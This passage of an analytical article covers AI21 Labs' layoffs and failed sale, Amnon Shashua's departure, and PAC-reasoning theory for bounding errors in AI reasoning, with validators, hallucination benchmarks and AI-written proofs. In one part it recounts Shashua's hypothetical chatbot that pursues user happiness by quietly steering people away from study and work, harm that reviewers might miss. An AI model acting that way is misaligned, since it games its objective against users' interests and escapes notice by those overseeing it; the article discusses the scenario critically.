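Each extra call also costs money and takes time. By May 2026 AI21 was presenting Maestro mainly as a way to manage this trade-off for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, the system predicts the cost and the probability of success for different combinations of models and tools, then runs simulations to find the best. It might choose one call to a cheap model for a question about opening hours, and a stronger model with two checks for a disputed payment. A good choice depends on accurate predictions, and the customer first has to define what counts as success.

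Calcalist reported that Maestro improves accuracy by "up to 50%", but did not specify a test, a model or a starting point. The figure could mean, for example, that accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, or that errors were halved, as in a rise from 90% to 95%. "Up to" also means that this is the best result, not the typical one. Customers therefore cannot tell from the figure whether Maestro would exceed the 95% that Shoham considered inadequate.

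Fnac's behaviour is somewhat better evidence of reliability. Shoham said that after the retailer gained confidence in the technology, it also used the technology to write thousands of replies to customers' questions about their purchases, such as what to do about a faulty vacuum cleaner. This is the seller's account, but Fnac would have had little reason to expand its use if it had found the first results unreliable.

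### The unclosed round and the search for a buyer

In November 2023 AI21 extended its latest funding round to $208 million, bringing its total funding to $336 million, according to Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023). In May 2025 the press reported a further $300 million round from Google and Nvidia, but Calcalist reported in January 2026 that it had never closed. Calcalist estimated AI21's annual revenue at roughly $50 million, essentially unchanged since 2023, and its staff at about 200, down from 260.

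Some accounts of AI21's funding still include $300 million from a round that did not close. On 7 July 2026 the reporter Meir Orbach correctly gave the total as about $336 million in Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. His Hebrew article on the news site ynet the same day, *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of the Employees* (Orbach, 2026), gave about $636 million and described the unclosed round as AI21's latest.

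By the end of 2025 AI21 was looking for a buyer. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* reported that the company wanted more than $2 billion, while potential buyers expected to pay much less and some mainly wanted its staff. Calcalist's *There are talks with Nvidia and others* reported that in January 2026 Shashua told Bloomberg, "There are talks with Nvidia, there are talks with others", but said nothing was close.

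Days later AI21 said it had not discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. In *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks*, Globes pointed to the word "acquisition" in the statement. Large technology companies had been hiring start-ups' employees and licensing their products instead of buying the companies, and the denial did not rule out such a deal.

AI21 then held talks with Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, but these also ended without a sale. On 18 May 2026 AI21 cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stopped selling its models. It said in a statement, published in Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, that the models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". AI21 also announced contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for Maestro, with Nebius among the customers.

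Sources told Calcalist that Nebius was paying for AI21's engineering team, much of which would move to Nebius (*After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*). AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the deal a commercial partnership.

### Shashua's departure

Shashua told AI21 in July 2026 that he intended to leave the company and its board. On 23 July, the day he announced that he would also step down as Mobileye's chief executive, a reporter asked him about AI21. He replied that he had stepped back there three or four years earlier and had since made it formal. *Amnon Shashua* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew article on ynet, includes the exchange. The article's summary reports him as saying that he "left" three or four years earlier, which is stronger than his answer in the text.

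Three or four years earlier means between mid-2022 and mid-2023, before Jamba and Maestro existed. Other evidence supports the claim, although it was convenient for a founder to make just after most of the staff had lost their jobs. Shashua did not co-write the *Jamba* paper, and he co-founded another AI company, now called doubleAI, in late 2023. In Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI*, industry sources said that he had never managed AI21 day to day, and some said that people there barely felt his presence.

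Shoham gave a slightly different account to Calcalist in April 2026. He said that Shashua had joined on condition that he would be actively involved, and that he had been, "both strategically and technologically", though less than the other two founders. Shashua remained chairman throughout and was still speaking for AI21 about hallucination in September 2023, so he shares responsibility for the company's direction. But the claims that Jamba made almost no errors and that unreliability was what held businesses back came from Shoham and Goshen, and there is no evidence that Shashua agreed with them.

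### Lack of money or a mistaken argument

The founders argued that errors keep businesses from using language models and that AI21 could sell businesses something more dependable. AI21's decline is weak evidence against the first claim, because a company can be right about a problem and still run out of money to solve it. Globes put OpenAI's total funding at $63 billion and Anthropic's at $46 billion. Even if AI21 had closed the extra round, its total would have been about 1% of OpenAI's. Calcalist's analysis of the layoffs said the focus on reliability "may have had merit", but also quoted critics who considered it an example of Shashua's habit of trying to educate the market instead of adapting to it.

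The second part is weaker. The Canadian company Cohere also concentrated on business customers and had no popular chatbot, yet Calcalist put its annualised revenue at about $200 million. Cohere had raised more than $2 billion, about six times as much as AI21, so funding may explain much of the difference in revenue. But AI21's revenue stayed flat for two years while it offered businesses a model that supposedly made almost no errors. Customers either did not believe this claim or did not value accuracy enough to choose Jamba over more capable models.

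Maestro sold better than the models, which suggests that some customers would pay for oversight if they could keep the model they preferred. It also needed far less capital than training a new Jamba. AI21 came to it late, after years of dividing its effort between models for business and Wordtune, a consumer writing assistant that it stopped developing in April 2025.

Shoham and Goshen discussed their own mistakes in a Hebrew interview with Globes in November 2026, *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour* (Gilad, 2026). Its introduction mentions four changes of business focus and a new product that Nvidia has embraced, and describes the parting with Shashua as healthy. That many changes in nine years would have hurt even a company with much more money, whatever it believed about reliability.

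## From fewer errors to guaranteed error limits, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Shashua told The Jerusalem Post that, according to research, nobody can guarantee that a machine will keep to particular human values. He said a very intelligent machine "can find ways to overcome those values". In his example, the makers of a popular chatbot want users to feel happier. The system finds that less intelligent people seem happier, so it encourages users to go out instead of studying or working. People might not notice until a "generation of dumb people" had grown up.

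*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) had described the same chatbot four years earlier and proved a simple guarantee for systems trained in a simulator. If a person watches 60 random runs of the system and judges all of them acceptable, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all runs are unacceptable. But the person has to recognise a bad run, and someone reading the chatbot's conversations might never notice that users were becoming less intelligent. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which Shashua co-wrote, proved within its theoretical model that weakening an unwanted behaviour without removing it does not guarantee safety.

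Shashua nevertheless told the newspaper that it was too early for new regulation, or even for concern, because "we're not there yet". He argued that regulation should follow the technology. If the United States restricted something still five years away and China did not, China could be the first to automate great scientists.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's claims that the chatbot scenario needed no technological leap and that training such systems in the real world was categorically unsafe. The example also weakens his argument, because if a harm takes a generation to show, waiting for the technology before making rules may mean making them a generation too late.

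### PAC-reasoning

Shashua's new company, AAI (now doubleAI), promised systems that control errors at every step, according to CTech's *Amnon Shashua's new AI venture aims to push the limits*. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues set out the theory in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024). The paper credits Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz with conceiving it, doing the formal analysis and writing it, so it is better evidence of Shashua's views than most of AI21's papers.

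PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. "Approximately" means that the result may be wrong in up to a small share ε of cases. "Probably" means that there is a small probability δ that the share of wrong results exceeds ε.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoner. The first two follow psychologists' division of human thought into fast, intuitive System 1 and slower, reflective System 2. An intuitive reasoner relies on an actor, a model that proposes the next step. A reflective reasoner also has a critic, which estimates how promising each proposal is, so the reasoner can compare several and abandon the poor ones. The paper adds System 3, a precise reasoner, which tests proposals with a validator before building on them.

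Suppose a company wants a program that calculates wages from timesheets. The actor proposes subtracting the start time of each shift from the end time, and the critic approves because programs often do this. The validator runs the step on real timesheets, and a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 comes out as minus 16 hours. The reasoner rejects the proposal and tries another.

For problems too hard to solve directly, the paper assumes a decomposition oracle, which splits them into smaller ones. Here the smaller problems might be hours, overtime and tax. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a component that a proof assumes without explaining how to build it. The reasoner can also stop and answer "I don't know" when it has no reliable step to take.

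The case for all this testing is that small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

At 500 steps it is below 1%. To get 100 steps right 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time. A critic with a fixed error rate therefore becomes inadequate on a long enough chain, even if it works well on short ones.

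Theorem 1 gives the number of samples, *m*, that the reasoner needs to keep the error of the whole chain within a chosen limit:

$$m\ge\frac{2T}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{kT}{\delta}$$

*T* is the largest number of steps and *k* is the number of proposals at each step. With 100 steps, 10 proposals per step and 5% for both ε and δ, the first part is 2 × 100 / 0.05 = 4,000. The second part is the natural logarithm of 10 × 100 / 0.05, which is ln(20,000), or about 9.9. The reasoner therefore needs about 4,000 × 9.9 = 39,600 samples.

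The required number of samples is large because each step can use only a small part of the permitted error. A 5% limit spread over 100 steps allows each step about one failure in 2,000 cases, and a step that fails that often still has a 37% chance of passing 2,000 tests in a row. Raising the number of proposals per step from 10 to 1,000 increases the requirement only to about 58,000 samples, so the actor can try many unlikely ideas. Doubling the number of steps, by contrast, slightly more than doubles the requirement.

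### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's most demanding requirement is the validator. A program might run 39,600 tests in seconds, but a payroll clerk who needs two minutes per timesheet would take 1,320 hours. For some work, such as judging whether a summary is fair, there may be no agreed test. A validator can also be wrong. If it overlooks unpaid holidays, the reasoner can meet its error limit by the validator's standard and still underpay people.

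*Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows how to learn the validator. Its guarantee depends on caps on how many wrong steps the learner accepts and how many correct ones it rejects before it masters the task. If each cap is 50 mistakes, and the combined error limit and the failure probability are both 5%, the first stage of training needs about 16,000 random examples. The finished system gives incorrect reasoning on at most 2.5% of problems. Something still has to tell the learner when it has made a mistake, so the method reduces but does not remove the need for an expert judge.

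The oracle poses a similar problem. If it splits the wage calculation into hours, overtime and tax but omits public holidays, every part can pass its test and the total will still be wrong.

The samples must also resemble the cases the system will handle. Timesheets from June are a poor guide to Christmas shifts, and a change in the law can make all the samples out of date. Even with good samples, the limit applies to the average across all cases, so a 5% error rate could consist entirely of mistakes about night workers.

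Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reported no experiments, so the paper offers no evidence about how often these conditions hold. The first practical test came in March 2026, when doubleAI announced that its WarpSpeed system had rewritten cuGraph, an Nvidia software library, and made it 3.6 times faster on average. The company partly credited "PAC Reasoning and Verification", in which one component searches for difficult test inputs and another judges the outputs. It said leading coding agents had produced buggy code in about 40% of the tasks.

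That figure comes from a competitor, and the announcement gave no error rate for WarpSpeed. Difficult inputs help find bugs, but they are not a random sample of normal use, so passing them does not by itself establish the limit in Theorem 1.

### Models that correct themselves

The 37% figure applies only if the model corrects none of its errors. Reasoning models often recheck their work, and even a modest ability to catch mistakes changes the figure. The table is based on a starting error rate of 1% and the assumption that the model fixes every mistake it catches.

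| Share of errors caught | Error left per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine errors in ten allows a chain ten times as long for the same chance of success. If a second check catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the chain can be ten times longer again. A few extra checks could support very long chains, but only if the checks fail independently. A model that has misread a clause in a contract will probably misread it again when it checks its own work.

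The starting rate may not be fixed either. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured success at each step on logic problems that become harder as the solution proceeds. Small models deteriorated faster than linearly with the number of steps, worse than the simple argument predicts. Frontier models also deteriorated, but less.

Shashua's own work treats correction as a form of search. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) uses the example of proving that *a*² + *b*² = 6*c*² has no solution in positive whole numbers without common factors. A solver might first check whether the two sides are odd or even, which leads nowhere if *a* and *b* are both odd. Dividing by 3 works, because the right side leaves no remainder while the left side always leaves 1 or 2. A textbook would print only the successful attempt,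 so a model that learns by imitating textbooks gets no examples of abandoning a bad idea and going back.

They argued that several other training methods, including reinforcement learning, can also fail on such problems. Reinforcement learning lets a model make many attempts and rewards the successful ones. Their alternative, the "Diligent Learner", follows one line of reasoning until it succeeds or fails. If it fails, it returns to an earlier choice and tries another. It needs a validator to recognise success. They assumed one was available and referred to the PAC-reasoning paper for how to validate reasoning.

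Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, agreed about imitation but reached a more favourable result for reinforcement learning. They modelled reasoning as a walk through a maze with *W* branches, each containing *K* stages with *L* parallel routes. A model trained only on the shortest paths needed time proportional to *W* × *L<sup>K</sup>* to reach its target. A model rewarded for arriving, with a penalty for long walks, learned to leave dead ends and needed time proportional to *W* × *K*. With three branches, ten stages and five routes, the expression is about 29 million for the first model and 30 for the second.

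This shows that a model can learn to backtrack without a validator for each step. It does not refute Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who claimed only that reinforcement learning fails on some problems. The maze still has a perfect verifier, which stops the walk at the target, and a model working on a business question usually has nothing equivalent. Self-correction can therefore invalidate the assumption of a fixed error rate, but it does not guarantee a limit on errors.

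Shashua draws the same contrast when he describes doubleAI. He told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), that the AI giants rely primarily on reinforcement learning. But according to NEWSru.co.il, doubleAI's mathematical system proposes hypotheses, checks them and learns from its successes, like the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero was itself trained by reinforcement learning, so the practical difference lies more in what the checker does after training. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026), the company's "verifier" also examines finished code and passes only the parts it can prove correct.

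### Answering "I don't know"

A reasoner with a validator can decline to answer when its proposals fail, but an ordinary language model has to decide whether to answer without that check. Leading models differ greatly in how well they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

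The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). The other three come from "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes each model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
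|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

Like the results of AI21's test of refusals, this rate means little without a second measure, here the model's accuracy. It is also a poor guide to general ability, since Astra came second in the firm's overall ranking even though it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

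Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed, which is some evidence against the view that dependable refusals need a separate validator. But 4% is an average on one test, and a bank cannot assume the same rate for its customers' questions. PAC-reasoning would give the bank an error limit for its own questions, provided it had a validator and enough representative samples.

### The "glass ceiling" in mathematics

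Shashua told Globes in September 2023 that language models had a "glass ceiling", and his main example was science. He asked whether AI could imitate a great mathematician or physicist, invent the theory of relativity or develop calculus. He said this required a kind of abstraction that "language models have not been trained for", and that it would be the next stage of AI. Five months later, he told The Jerusalem Post that he expected AI that could be a great mathematician in five to ten years.

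He was still sceptical of the leading models in March 2026. In a post on X, quoted in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code* (Schweiger, 2026), he attributed AI's successes in competitions to "three hidden crutches": plenty of training data, trivial verification and short reasoning chains. He wrote that performance collapses if even one is removed.

Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their plus and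 minus signs. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant because the minus signs allow many terms to cancel. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table, so no such method exists for it.

Shashua called Claude's solution "dumbfounding" in the interview that Globes published in English on 2 December. He said a human mathematician would never have thought of the tools Claude used. He compared the moment to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose moves baffled experts, and said an AI scientist would have found such a thing hard to believe a few years earlier.

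Shashua's 2023 doubt about mathematics was wrong if he meant that systems built on language models could never reach this stage. He did qualify it by saying that the models "have not been trained for this", and developers have since trained them differently. He was right that AI would reach this stage, but it took less than three years rather than the five to ten he forecast. His claim about crutches became outdated faster. Claude wrote up its proof, a long chain of reasoning, in a 70-page article, and the system did not collapse, although verification was still available.

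### Where validators exist

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Lean is a better validator than the PAC-reasoning paper requires. It needs no samples, and errors do not accumulate, so 10,000 accepted steps are as reliable as ten. Mathematics is also where AI has advanced most, which supports Shashua's emphasis on checking.

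It is weaker evidence for his company's method, because general models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced these proofs. The models' success also doesn't depend entirely on Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, discussed the 722 papers that OpenAI had released in October. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 papers without code, under 1%, over a sign error, though readers may find more mistakes.

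Lean checks the formal statement, but people still have to check that it means what the accompanying paper claims. The post recommended specific tests for AI-written code and noted that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's collection.

News reports can misdescribe even a correct result. In October 2026 doubleAI announced an advance in graph theory that had cost under $2,000. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) reported that the company had solved the "longest path problem". According to NEWSru.co.il, it had improved a constant from 4/3 to 8/5 in a problem about girth, the length of the shortest loop in a network, and had checked the work in Lean. This is the first progress on the problem since 1988, but not a complete solution.

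According to the introduction to the Hebrew version of his latest Globes interview, Shashua said the revolution has not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry because they lack absolute verification. This is already only partly true of software. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean proof verifying the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

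Cryptography suits this treatment because designers can define exactly what a secure protocol must do. Most software lacks such a definition, as do Fnac's replies to customers.
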